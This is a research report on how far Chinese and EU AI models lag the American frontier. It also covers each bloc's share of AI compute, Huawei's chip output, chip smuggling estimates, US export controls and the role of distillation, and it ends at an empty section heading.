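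The company chooses the weights in its index by hand, and by scaling01's count 58% of the weight went to short coding problems and agent tasks, in which a model carries out a series of steps by itself. Kimi K3 was strong at such tasks and ranked first in a web page design contest. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, it still trailed GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months old. The appropriate lag for modelling the race is therefore shorter if the outcome depends on coding than if it depends on mathematical research.

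The index is also unsuitable for measuring change over time, because the company keeps replacing its tests. In April 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026) listed GPT-5.5 at 60 and Kimi K2.6 at 54. In June, Artificial Analysis (2026) scored the same models at 55 and 43 on version 4.1, which widened the gap from six points to 12. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 66 when Artificial Analysis (2026) tested it on 1 September and 53 on version 4.3 a few days later.

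| Date (2026) | Index version | Best American model | Best Chinese open-weight model | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | Before 4.1 | GPT-5.5, 60 | Kimi K2.6 and MiMo-V2.5-Pro, 54 | 6 |
| Mid-June | 4.1 | Claude Fable 5, 60 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and MiniMax M3, 44 | 16 |
| Mid-July | Probably 4.1 | Claude Fable 5, 60 | Kimi K3, 57 | 3 |
| September | 4.3 | Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, 53 | GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, at least 42 | At most 11 |
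| November | Probably 5.0 | Claude Fable 5.2, 65 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, 47 | 18 |

The November scores come from the Tom's Hardware article *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, which mentions a recent change of method but not the version number. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* gives the version as 5.0.1, with nine tests.

The gap grew from three points in July to 18 in November, partly because the tests changed. Claude Fable 5 and Kimi K3 were three points apart in July. On version 4.3, Artificial Analysis scored Claude Fable 5 at 50 and Kimi K3 at 42 or more, so the same two models may have been up to eight points apart. Harder tests seem to widen the gap, either because they measure differences that easier tests miss or because Chinese developers had not yet trained for them.

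### Is the lag growing again?

Epoch put the gap between Z.ai's GLM-5.3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at six to seven months, according to Tom's Hardware, which says the release of Claude Fable 5.2 has probably widened it. The software organisation Mozilla had estimated in September that open-weight models were three to six months behind.

The lag could grow this much between Chinese releases even if neither side changed pace. Kimi K3 was about five months behind when it came out. If no Chinese model had improved on it by late September, Epoch's rule would have given a lag of about seven months. A new Chinese flagship could shorten the lag again, so a single autumn measurement cannot show that the trend has reversed.

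The nine-month figure in Tom's Hardware is a forecast of how far Chinese developers could fall behind if obstacles to distillation hold them back further. Some evidence supports this forecast. Reuters reported that Z.ai had delayed releases for lack of advanced chips, and American companies had several new models while the best Chinese one stood at 47. But the measurements don't show that the lag has already reached nine months.

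### Which way the errors run

Public scores understate the American lead, partly because they leave out models that American companies have not released to the public. Anthropic's staff had a version of Claude Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before its launch, and Anthropic never released the later Claude Mythos 5 to the public, so outsiders could not test it. Safety filters also lower some scores. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* explains that Claude Fable 5 passed flagged requests to the older Claude Opus 4.8, including about 8% of the tasks in the Artificial Analysis index. American companies also do more safety testing before release, which scaling01 thinks could add another month to the true lag.

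Training to the test has the same effect. Epoch says that open-weight models tend to do worse than closed models on private benchmarks, plausibly because developers of open-weight models work harder to improve scores on public ones. One exception is Kimi K3, which came second, ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol, on AA-Briefcase, Artificial Analysis's private test of long office tasks.

Chinese models have a price advantage, though a smaller one than their reputation for being cheap suggests. In July a task on the index cost $0.94 with Kimi K3 and $1.80 with Claude Opus 4.8, which had almost the same score. GPT-5.6 Sol scored slightly higher than Kimi K3 for $1.04, and Grok 4.5 scored three points lower for $0.31. The lag could be very small for a customer on a fixed budget, which matters in a contest for users, but a government worried about the first superintelligence would care more about the best model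 available at any price.

### Europe's best model

The EU's strongest developer is the French company Mistral AI. Its Mistral Large 4 scores 26 on version 5.0 of the Artificial Analysis index, according to a gallery of models kept by the AI researcher Raschka. The best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scores 47, and the American leader, Claude Fable 5.2, scores 65. Mistral is therefore 21 points behind the best Chinese model, which is 18 points behind the American one. Mistral Large 4 does best in knowledge work (40.6) and much worse in coding (18.9) and science (13.0), the two areas that matter most for using AI to speed up AI research.

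Europe is also behind smaller American companies. In November, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave 31 points to Inkling 2 Small, from the American start-up Thinking Machines, and expected it to become the best open-weight model from outside China once the company published its parameters.

If Mistral Large 4 is about as good as the Chinese models MiMo-V2.5-Pro and Kimi K2.6, it was 12 to 15 months behind the American frontier in late November 2026. This estimate takes two uncertain steps. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5-Pro has the same score as Mistral's model, 26 points, but on version 4.3. In April it had tied with Kimi K2.6, whose ECI score falls between those of the best American models of August and November 2025.

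Either step could be wrong by several months. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 both scored 53 points on version 4.3, but Artificial Analysis' later listings, *GPT-6 Astra* and *Claude Fable 5.1*, show scores of 57 and 50. MiMo-V2.5-Pro may also have been weaker than Kimi K2.6 in ways that the April tests missed.

Mistral Medium 3, released in May 2025, scores 134.9 on ECI, close to the 134.1 of a Claude 3.5 Sonnet version released six and a half months earlier. Europe's lag may therefore have roughly doubled in 18 months. But Epoch's interval for Mistral Medium 3 goes down to 124.9, slightly below GPT-4's score, so Europe may already have been much further behind in 2025.

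These figures leave out London-based Google DeepMind, which Epoch listed under both the United States and the United Kingdom at the end of 2025. DeepMind's Gemini 3 Pro had the highest score in Epoch's table at that time.

### Ranges for a modeller

A reasonable estimate for late 2026 is that the best Chinese models match the best American models of five to nine months earlier, with seven months as the central value. Kimi K2.6 and Kimi K3 were each about five months behind on the day of their release. The upper end of the range allows for unreleased American models and the reported slowdown in China. Estimates of one to three months are for everyday usefulness and date from July, when Kimi K3 was new.

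A modeller who needs the forward-looking lag should use roughly seven to 14 months for China. That range is less certain because it depends on a July forecast and an estimated score for Mythos Preview.

A reasonable backward-looking estimate of the EU's lag is 10 to 18 months. The evidence is much weaker than for China because it depends on one company and on comparisons between different versions of an index. The ranking of the three blocs is more certain than the gaps between them, since no plausible error in these scores would put Mistral Large 4 ahead of Kimi K3.1 Pro.

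## How much computing power does each have, and can China close the gap?

About 72% of the AI computing power shipped since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, according to the October 2026 estimate in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. The EU probably has 2% to 4%. Other published figures for China vary from 5% to 30%, mostly because they count different things.

### What the published shares count

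Epoch AI derived the 72% and 10% from customs records and domestic production figures, so the percentages count chips by location and include those China makes itself.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) counts by owner instead, and puts the Chinese companies' share at just over 5% at the end of 2025. The estimate starts from the number of chips that Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei had supplied, and divides them among owners using company accounts, market research and news reports. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) together owned 71%. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* explains that these figures count the compute OpenAI rents from Microsoft under Microsoft.

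The 5% figure leaves out smuggled chips, which could account for most of the difference between 5% and 10%. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, or about 3% of the world's stock, which implies a world total of about 22 million. China had about 1.2 million from legal purchases and its own factories, so the smuggled chips would bring it to almost 1.9 million, or 8.5% of the total. Its share would be about 7% using the low estimate of 290,000 smuggled H100-equivalents, and about 13% using the high estimate of 1.6 million.

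Older figures cover only the large groups of AI chips, or clusters, that researchers had identified. In May 2025, Epoch AI found that the United States had about three-quarters of these clusters' performance and China had 15%. *The AI Weekly* (2026), a newsletter from the bank MUFG, gives the same shares and puts the EU under 5%, but presents them as shares of all AI computing power. According to Awesome Capital's *Are China AI Investors Due for Reality* (2025), the known clusters made up only 10% to 20% of the world total. The Federal Reserve (2026) warns that its Chinese cluster figures are lower bounds because they include only verified systems. China's share could still be too high if researchers missed a larger fraction of American capacity than of Chinese capacity.

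China's share of the world's AI compute also depends on the unit of measurement. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about Europe's future with AI, puts it at about 11% when measured by electrical power, but only about 5% in H100-equivalents. Chinese chips use more electricity for the same work, so measuring power overstates China's share. Counting computing hubs overstates it even more, because a small hub counts as much as a huge one. GZERO Media's *AI is global, but its powerhouses aren’t* cites an Oxford University report that found 87 AI computing hubs run by American companies, 39 by Chinese companies and six by European ones, which gives China about 30% of the total.

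| Source and date | What it counts | US | China | EU or Europe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Compute shipped since 2022, by country of destination | 72% | About 10% | No figure |
| Epoch AI, end of 2025 | Compute by owner, without smuggled or rented chips | Over 70% for five companies alone | Just over 5% | No figure |
| Epoch AI and MUFG, 2025 | Performance of known clusters, by location | About 75% | 15% | EU under 5% |
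| Europe 2031, 2026 | Power of AI data centres and chips | No current figure | About 11% | Europe about 5% |
| GZERO Media | Number of computing hubs, by operator | About 67% | About 30% | Europe about 5% |

A reasonable estimate is that about 10% of AI chips are in China, with a range of 7% to 13%. These figures exclude chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

### How much does the EU have?

Europe 2031's 5% figure covers the whole continent, including Norway and the United Kingdom, so the EU's share must be lower. Even 5% may be too high. Europe 2031 expects Europe to have about 2 gigawatts (GW) of AI data centres by the end of 2026. It puts the world total at about 30 GW at the start of that year, currently growing about 2.2-fold a year. At that rate, the total would reach roughly 66 GW by the end of the year, and Europe's share would be 3%.

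The count of European sites may also be too low, because it covers only sites of at least 10 megawatts that the researchers could find in public sources. If Europe has between 3% and 5%, the EU would have about 2% to 4% after subtracting Norway and Britain. This rough estimate fits the figure of under 5% for known clusters.

EU companies own less than that. *The EU's AI Boom Could Undermine its Own Chip Strategy* (Soares, 2026) lists some of the largest current projects. Mistral has arranged for 13,800 Nvidia chips at a data centre near Paris, and Deutsche Telekom is installing almost 10,000 in Munich. The cloud company Nscale will start with 12,600 at Sines in Portugal and expand to more than 66,000 from 2027, but these are for Microsoft. If Mistral's chips are from Nvidia's Blackwell generation, each has the computing power of about 2.5 H100s, so Mistral would have about 35,000 H100-equivalents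 at the site.

The EU also plans up to five "gigafactories", sites with at least 100,000 advanced chips each. One such site with Blackwell chips would have as much computing power as about 250,000 H100s. Europe 2031 forecasts that Europe's share of world compute will rise to 8% in 2028 and fall back to just over 5% by 2031. Europe's capacity would still grow to almost 21 GW, but other regions are building too. The forecast assumes that companies will complete most of the European projects they have announced.

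### How fast the total is growing

Quarterly sales of AI computing power grow about 2.5-fold a year, doubling every nine months, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. At that rate, about 60% of all the AI computing power ever sold was sold in the past 12 months. A country that had 10% of the world's AI computing power and received no new chips for a year would fall to 4%. Shares based on several years of shipments may therefore not reflect how much a bloc is getting now.

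China's share of AI computing power has been falling, according to Epoch AI's count of who owns it. In the third quarter of 2026 alone, Google's partner Broadcom shipped the equivalent of 2 million Nvidia H100s in Google's own chips. Epoch AI expects Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, to produce the equivalent of 880,000 H100s in all of 2026.

The largest individual sites differ even more than the national totals. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* describes a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia with about 81,000 H100-equivalents. That is 7% of the total at SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, which implies almost 1.2 million there. Analysts followed Horinger's construction in satellite images. They took moving cooling fans and water vapour as signs that a building was running, and estimated its compute from its cooling equipment, the chips available to Huawei and the company's statements.

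Horinger grew from 19,000 H100-equivalents in June 2025 to 81,000 in August 2026. Epoch AI expects it to reach 141,000 in early 2028, about an eighth of Colossus 2's present size. Cluster size matters because the chips in a training run have to exchange data constantly, which is harder when they are spread over distant sites.

### Buying chips legally

Chinese companies can get compute by buying foreign chips with American permission, buying Chinese chips, buying smuggled ones or renting chips in other countries.

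For several years, Nvidia sold China weakened chips that stayed within US export limits. The last important one was the H20. According to Epoch AI, China bought almost $18 billion worth of H20s before the United States restricted their sale in April 2025, but these amounted to only about 220,000 H100-equivalents. The United States lifted the restriction in July, and China then restricted imports of the chip.

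In January 2026 the United States also opened the way for sales to China of the H200, which has roughly the same raw computing power as the H100. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, estimates in *China's AI Chip Deficit* that 3 million H200s in 2026 would give China more compute than it could produce at home until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. That would also exceed China's entire stock of compute at the end of 2025. But Chinese customs stopped H200s at the border to protect the domestic chip industry, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI lab Moonshot reportedly looked at European data centers*.

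### Making chips at home

Huawei's main AI chip for 2026 is the Ascend 950. Its stronger version does about half as much arithmetic per second as Nvidia's H100, released in 2022. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 and Nvidia 5.9 million. Adjusted for the power of each chip, Huawei's output would equal 880,000 H100s and Nvidia's 23 million, which puts Huawei at just under 4% of Nvidia's total. The end of the estimate most favourable to Huawei is 6%.

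A shortage of memory is currently Huawei's main constraint. An AI chip's logic die, the piece of silicon that does the arithmetic, needs memory close by to supply it with data. The best chips use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is made of stacked layers of memory. Chinese companies bought more than 10 million foreign HBM stacks before an American ban took effect in December 2024. Huawei used much of this stockpile in 2025, and Epoch AI expects it to run out in 2026. The main Chinese producer, CXMT, only started making HBM in quantity this year.

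Epoch AI expects Huawei's 2026 chips to get their memory from these sources:

- About 750,000 use a slower kind of memory that Chinese companies can already make in large numbers.
- About 430,000 use foreign HBM from the stockpile or from smuggling in 2025.
- About 240,000 use Chinese HBM.
- About 80,000 use HBM that smugglers brought in more recently.

Slower memory is less of a problem when a model reads a user's request than when it writes the answer. This is because the model does a lot of arithmetic for each piece of data it fetches while reading, but has to fetch its parameters again and again while writing. Huawei designed a version of the Ascend 950 with the slower memory for reading requests and is keeping its HBM for writing answers.

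If Huawei had to rely on Chinese HBM alone, Nvidia's output in 2026 would be about 200 times Huawei's. Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM, and its chips do 2.7 times as much computing per gigabyte of memory (73 × 2.7 ≈ 200). By 2028 Nvidia should have only 11 times as much usable HBM, because CXMT is expanding fast. But Nvidia's chips should by then do about nine times as much computing per gigabyte, so the overall ratio would still be about 100, which is the basis for Epoch AI's forecast of 1%. Huawei's output would be around 1 million H100-equivalents in 2028, a little more than in 2026, while Nvidia's would grow to almost 100 million.

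The 1% forecast is somewhat low for China as a whole. It excludes chips with slower memory, which make up half of Huawei's production in 2026, although Huawei's published plans include no more of them. It also excludes chips from other Chinese designers, such as Cambricon and Alibaba, which compete with Huawei for CXMT's memory. If Huawei had ten times as much smuggled HBM as Chinese HBM, its 2028 output would rise to about 11% of Nvidia's, but Epoch AI considers smuggling on that scale implausible.

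Huawei's other problem is manufacturing, because its partner SMIC can't buy ASML's most advanced machines. SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors on a square millimetre, compared with 224 million for the TSMC process that Nvidia will use for Rubin, its next generation of chips. Some of Huawei's earlier supply came from outside China. When analysts took apart an Ascend 910C, Huawei's best chip of 2025, they found logic dies from TSMC and memory from South Korea.

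Huawei could make up for fewer transistors per square millimetre with larger dies, but a larger die is more likely to have a defect. If defects fall at random with an average of D per square millimetre, a die with area A has none with probability

exp(−D × A).

The logic dies in Huawei's Ascend 950 are about 400 square millimetres, compared with about 665 in the 910C. Epoch AI thinks Huawei chose the smaller size to get more working dies out of SMIC's process. At a hypothetical rate of one defect per 1,000 square millimetres, 67% of the smaller dies would work, compared with 51% of the larger ones. Huawei also plans to stack logic dies vertically, but its first AI chip with this design isn't due until 2030, two years after Nvidia's.

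Even under optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory, Epoch AI calculates that Huawei would make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, at most 18% of what Epoch expects from Nvidia in 2028. Huawei is closer to Nvidia in connecting chips. It plans to ship systems that link 8,192 of them, which could partly make up for the weakness of each chip. But distant chips have to share connections, and Huawei hasn't published the measurements outsiders would need to judge how well this works.

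Measuring in H100-equivalents probably overstates Huawei's computing power, because the unit reflects a chip's theoretical performance. Huawei's software is less mature than Nvidia's, so its chips are idle more often. DeepSeek, one of the leading Chinese AI developers, tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips but went back to Nvidia after Huawei's engineers could not get a training run to finish. If the comparison is based on how fast chips move data to and from memory, however, Huawei's output rises from 1.4% of Nvidia's in 2026 to 3.2% in 2028.

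### Smuggling

Epoch AI estimated smuggling in two ways. The first starts with indictments and news investigations, which describe about 280,000 H100-equivalents that smugglers allegedly diverted or that went missing in 2024 and 2025. Two cases make up about 90% of this total. In the larger, American prosecutors accused employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of equipment. In the other, the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia could account for only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites.

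Some of the chips in known smuggling cases may never have reached China, so Epoch AI reduced the total. It then scaled the total up to account for undiscovered cases, assuming that investigators find about a quarter of all smuggling. The estimate depends heavily on this rate, since 100,000 chips in known cases would imply a million smuggled chips if investigators find 10% of smuggling, but only 125,000 if they find 80%. Epoch AI chose a quarter partly because investigators seem to detect tax evasion and company fraud at similar rates. Its median estimate was 530,000 H100-equivalents.

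The second method starts with sellers in China, where trading these chips is legal. Reporters had found dozens of dealers, and the analysts multiplied plausible numbers of dealers by plausible sales per dealer. For 2024 they assumed between 38 and 150 dealers, most of whom sold between about 200 and 12,000 chips a year. They added about a fifth for chips that buyers had smuggled in without a dealer. This method gave a median of 700,000. The analysts blended the two methods to reach a final estimate of 660,000, about as much as Elon Musk's AI company xAI had at the time.

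The two methods aren't fully independent, because some cases appear in both, but other evidence also suggests that smuggling is large. The newsletter ChinaTalk estimated the total at 452,000 H100-equivalents. In trade statistics for 2024 and 2025, Epoch AI found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. The evidence shows that smuggling is large, but it isn't good enough to determine whether smuggling supplied a fifth of China's compute or more than half.

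### Renting abroad

Chinese companies that can't buy Blackwell chips can rent them abroad. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of advanced AI chips as the United States tightened export controls on China. Companies in those countries built data centres and sold computing time to Chinese customers.

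Chinese developers have also looked for computing power in Europe. According to Tom's Hardware, Moonshot AI negotiated with at least one data centre there for clusters of 8,000 or more chips. It mainly wanted the chips for running models, but also asked about training. Nvidia had told data centres to keep Chinese customers below half of their business.

There is no good public estimate of how much computing power Chinese companies rent. This matters for any model of an AI race, because rented compute could be a large part of what a Chinese developer uses for its best system. A foreign government can also cut off rented compute faster than any other supply.

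### Export controls from 2019 to 2026

American export controls have repeatedly blocked one way for China to get computing power and left another open. The first controls covered chip-making machines and particular companies, including Huawei, which Washington added to its list of restricted companies in 2019. On 7 October 2022, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began to restrict exports of all advanced AI chips to China. It defined these chips by their computing power and by how fast they could exchange data with other chips.

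Chip companies could get around the second test by slowing the connections, so BIS dropped it a year later. Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules* (2023) explains that the new rules limited total computing power and computing power per unit of chip area. The limit per unit of area stopped buyers from using a larger number of smaller chips instead. From 17 November 2023, the rules also covered foreign branches of companies headquartered in China.

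In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration went much further with the AI Diffusion Rule. According to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025), the rule introduced a worldwide licence requirement for advanced chips and the parameters of the largest closed models. In May, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would withdraw the rule. The same day, BIS warned that anyone using certain Huawei Ascend chips risked breaking American law, as Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips* reported.

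Washington tightened controls on sales to China in April by requiring a licence for the H20, then dropped the requirement in July. A larger relaxation came on 15 January 2026, when BIS announced in *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) that it would consider applications to sell the H200 and similar or weaker chips to China case by case, after years of presuming that it would refuse. Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift* lists a 25% tariff, a volume limit and third-party testing among the conditions for sellers. Chinese buyers also had to check their own customers to prevent banned organisations from using the chips remotely, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

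The controls tightened again later in the year. On 31 May, BIS confirmed that the 2023 restriction on foreign branches of Chinese companies still applied. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) says this had become unclear after the Diffusion Rule was withdrawn. A rule on renting followed in November.

### The remote-access rule

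Since 19 November 2026, the new rule has required a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre outside the United States that gives Chinese companies more than a set amount of computing power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the limit at about 750 H100s. VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips* compares it to about 330 of Nvidia's more advanced chips, each doing more than twice as much work as an H100. Moonshot was asking for about 24 times that number.

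WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes the rest of the rule. Data centres that already provide large amounts of compute to Chinese companies have 90 days to get a licence to continue. Chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil now need a licence whoever the customers are, unless the recipient is an American company and its supplier files monthly reports. Data centres that only run systems that recommend products or posts can get an exemption. The rule also formally abolished the Diffusion Rule.

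The rule's legal basis is uncertain. BIS had advised that providing computing power wasn't an export, because the customer received no goods, software or technology. It had also asked Congress for new powers over remote access, and a bill to grant them passed the House of Representatives in January 2026 but hasn't become law. WilmerHale therefore doubts that BIS has the authority for every part of the rule. BIS now claims that renting chips to Chinese companies has been illegal since 2023, which surprised companies that thought they were obeying the law.

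China's foreign ministry said the rule violated understandings between the two governments and promised to respond. By early December the 90 days had not run out, so it was too soon to tell how much rented compute Chinese developers would lose.

### Do the controls really restrict China?

Dealers in China resell smuggled chips for about 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price, according to Epoch AI. This markup is good evidence that the chips are hard to get legally, since buyers would otherwise have little reason to pay it.

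The H20 sales also suggest why Chinese buyers turned to smugglers. Buyers paid almost $18 billion for legal H20s equivalent to 220,000 H100s, or about $80,000 per H100-equivalent. The servers in the Supermicro case cost about $18,000 per H100-equivalent at the manufacturer's price, so even at double that price they would have cost less than half as much as the H20s. This comparison overstates the difference because it ignores memory.

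Chinese developers also keep choosing American chips when they can get them. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* predicted that this would continue for at least a few years, partly because software for Chinese chips was unstable and poorly documented. Moonshot's search for clusters in Europe fits that prediction. Janet Egan of the Center for a New American Security told TIME that limited access to advanced chips had been the main constraint on China's progress in AI.

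China's falling share of world compute is weaker evidence that export controls have had an effect. American companies increased their spending so much that China's share might have fallen even without the controls.

Beijing stopped H200s at the border even though the chips were legal. It would be unlikely to do that if it thought its developers desperately needed compute. It may have judged that Huawei's future mattered more than a year or two of faster progress, or it may have wanted better terms. Either way, US export controls caused only part of the shortage, and lifting them would not necessarily end it.

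### Do they speed up China's own chip industry?

Critics of the controls argue that they create a protected market for Chinese chips. The European Council on Foreign Relations, for example, says in *Tech race* that limits on chip-making machines encourage Beijing's drive for self-sufficiency. The limits also cost Western suppliers sales in a huge market, which weakens the companies that Western influence depends on.

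Some evidence supports this argument. Huawei overtook Nvidia as the main source of new AI compute in China in 2025, after official Nvidia sales had stopped. Chinese chips were already running popular models and starting to train them, according to Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape*. The delivery company Meituan claims to have trained a model with a trillion parameters on 50,000 Chinese chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* leaves open whether that claim is technically plausible.

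Epoch AI explains that export controls could help Huawei keep improving its chips by pushing Chinese developers to use them. When leading developers use a chip heavily, they find faults in its software, and the manufacturer can fix these and design a better successor. Nvidia has benefited from this for years. Epoch AI thinks that the process has only just begun for Huawei and that Huawei's software is still years behind.

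The Council on Foreign Relations replies that Huawei can't close the gap in any case, so selling China better chips would give up an American advantage. It claims that even a hundredfold increase in Huawei's production by 2027 would leave it with less than half of Nvidia's output. That seems exaggerated, since a hundred times Huawei's expected 2026 output would be 88 million H100-equivalents, close to what Epoch AI expects from Nvidia in 2028. But no forecast comes near such an increase, so the conclusion that Huawei can't close the gap holds for this decade.

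The critics' argument also depends on what Beijing would do if the controls were lifted. When Washington allowed H200 sales, Beijing blocked them and continued to support its own industry. Without the controls, China would probably still have pursued self-sufficiency, though perhaps with less help from its AI developers, who would have kept buying from Nvidia. The controls seem to have increased demand for Huawei's chips while limiting their number and quality. If Chinese companies learn to make HBM and advanced chipmaking machines in the 2030s, those limits will fade, but the demand will last. A modeller who expects superintelligence before 2030 should therefore give the controls more weight than one who expects it in 2040.

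### Which side would a chip shortage hurt more?

Epoch AI estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed as the United States to disruptions in semiconductor supply. It used input-output tables, which record how much each industry buys from every other, to trace chips through an economy and model what would happen if a crisis over Taiwan stopped supplies or the two countries cut off trade with each other. A carmaker that can't get chips, for example, also buys less from its other suppliers.

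The 2.7 figure covers whole economies and semiconductors in general, so it doesn't mean Chinese AI developers would lose 2.7 times as much compute as American ones. Nvidia depends on TSMC's factories in Taiwan for its most advanced chips, while Huawei's newest ones come mainly from SMIC in China. A war over Taiwan could therefore damage the American supply of new AI chips more than China's, even if China's economy suffered more overall. The United States would still have a much larger stock of existing chips, at least until they wore out or became obsolete.

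China's own chip factories also depend on foreign equipment. The European Council on Foreign Relations reports that the G7 and EU economies, South Korea and Taiwan supplied 81% of China's imports of chip-making machines in 2024, down from 89% a decade earlier. Japanese companies supplied 30% and Dutch companies 21%. Washington would need other governments' cooperation to cut off most of these machines.

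## Why is China's lag smaller than its shortage of computing power suggests?

Leading American developers have many times as much computing power as Chinese ones, yet the best Chinese models are only about seven months behind. This is partly because AI improves very quickly, so even a large shortage of computing power sets a follower back by months instead of many years. Spillover explains the rest, because it lets a follower get more capability out of each chip than the leader did.

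### From a compute ratio to a lag

The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, gives the most explicit estimate. According to ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, IFP estimates that the top American labs have about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese labs, even counting what Chinese companies rent abroad. On past trends, this should put the American labs about 13 months ahead. IFP thinks the Chinese labs make up about 6.5 of those months through distillation, which leaves a lag close to the measured one.

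The 13 months depend on the growth of *effective compute*, the amount of computing multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. Suppose the leader has R times the follower's compute, both have equally good algorithms, and effective compute grows G-fold a year. The follower then reaches the leader's present level after

12 × ln(R) / ln(G) months.

A 16-fold advantage corresponds to a 13-month lag if effective compute grows about 13-fold a year (G ≈ 13). This would happen if, for example, training compute grew 4.3-fold and algorithms became three times as efficient each year (4.3 × 3 ≈ 13).

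Halving the lag has the same effect as reducing the compute ratio to its square root, whatever the growth rate. If distillation cuts the lag from 13 months to 6.5, it helps as much as cutting the American compute advantage from 16-fold to fourfold. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* likewise compares distillation to giving Chinese companies four times as many chips.

The formula assumes that Chinese developers have the latest algorithms, so it already includes some spillover. If they got each algorithmic improvement only when they matched the American model that used it, they would have to close the gap through growth in compute alone, and the lag would be 23 months with compute growing 4.3-fold a year.

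The compute ratio is uncertain too. *Why America Wins*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, estimated that the United States had five times as much AI compute as China in 2024. The American and Chinese shares of 72% and 10% for October 2026 imply a ratio of about seven. The table shows the lag in months for different ratios and growth rates, without distillation.

| American compute advantage | G = 7.5 | G = 13 | G = 20 |
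|---|---|---|---|
| 5-fold | 10 | 8 | 6 |
| 7-fold | 12 | 9 | 8 |
| 10-fold | 14 | 11 | 9 |
| 16-fold | 17 | 13 | 11 |

The lowest growth rate assumes that each year training compute grows 2.5-fold, the same rate as world sales of AI computing power, and efficiency triples. The highest assumes that compute grows fivefold and efficiency fourfold each year.

The predicted lag exceeds the measured one by about ten months if the compute advantage is 16-fold and growth is slowest, but by almost nothing if the advantage is fivefold and growth (G) is 13. Distillation and other spillovers would have to account for this difference, so it is weak evidence about distillation unless the compute ratio is right. IFP also used experiments on distillation, but ChinaTalk calls this evidence scarce.

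A modeller could define spillover, S, as the share of the predicted lag that the follower makes up:

actual lag = (1 − S) × predicted lag.

If the predicted lag is 13 months and the actual lag is between five and nine months, S is between 0.3 and 0.6. If the actual lag is seven months, S is just under 0.5.

### What distillation can do

Distillation is especially useful as a substitute for *reinforcement learning*, in which a model tries to solve problems and learns from its successes. American companies now use over half their compute for such techniques, up from a twentieth in early 2024, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*. A follower can train on the solutions without running all the failed attempts.

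DeepSeek has done this with its own models. Training a small model on 800,000 examples from its most powerful one raised the small model's score on a mathematics test from 14.6% to 45.8%. But smaller models still score lower. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), the large DeepSeek-R1 scores 79.8% on AIME, a mathematics contest, compared with 72.6% for a distilled model with 32 billion parameters and 28.9% for one with 1.5 billion.

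The 800,000 examples contained about 4 billion tokens, the pieces of words that models process. Epoch AI estimates that the Chinese developer MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens from Anthropic's Claude, assuming 10 million exchanges of about 10,000 tokens each.

The amount of compute that distillation saves is harder to estimate. When DeepSeek distilled R1 into other models, the savings in early training were several-fold on a science test but at least a hundredfold on a mathematics test. For broader abilities, Epoch AI cites Olmo 3, an open model that beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training data. Distillation was only one of the methods behind that result, so its saving was at most sixfold. OpenAI's "mini" models probably have several times fewer parameters than the models they learned from. People who voted between GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini preferred GPT-5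 only about 56% of the time, although the mini models do much worse on some tests.

From this evidence, Epoch AI tentatively concludes that the savings from distillation are several-fold, but probably not tenfold. IFP's fourfold estimate fits that range. But the examples measure savings in different things, including data and parameters, and none directly measures how much a Chinese company saved by copying an American model.

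Distillation doesn't remove the need for chips. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, notes that how well distillation works depends partly on how much compute the copier has for training. Epoch AI says companies still need to do their own reinforcement learning to build models that reason well in many settings. Leaders can also withhold their best models, and followers can't copy those until they are released.

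### Other advantages of following

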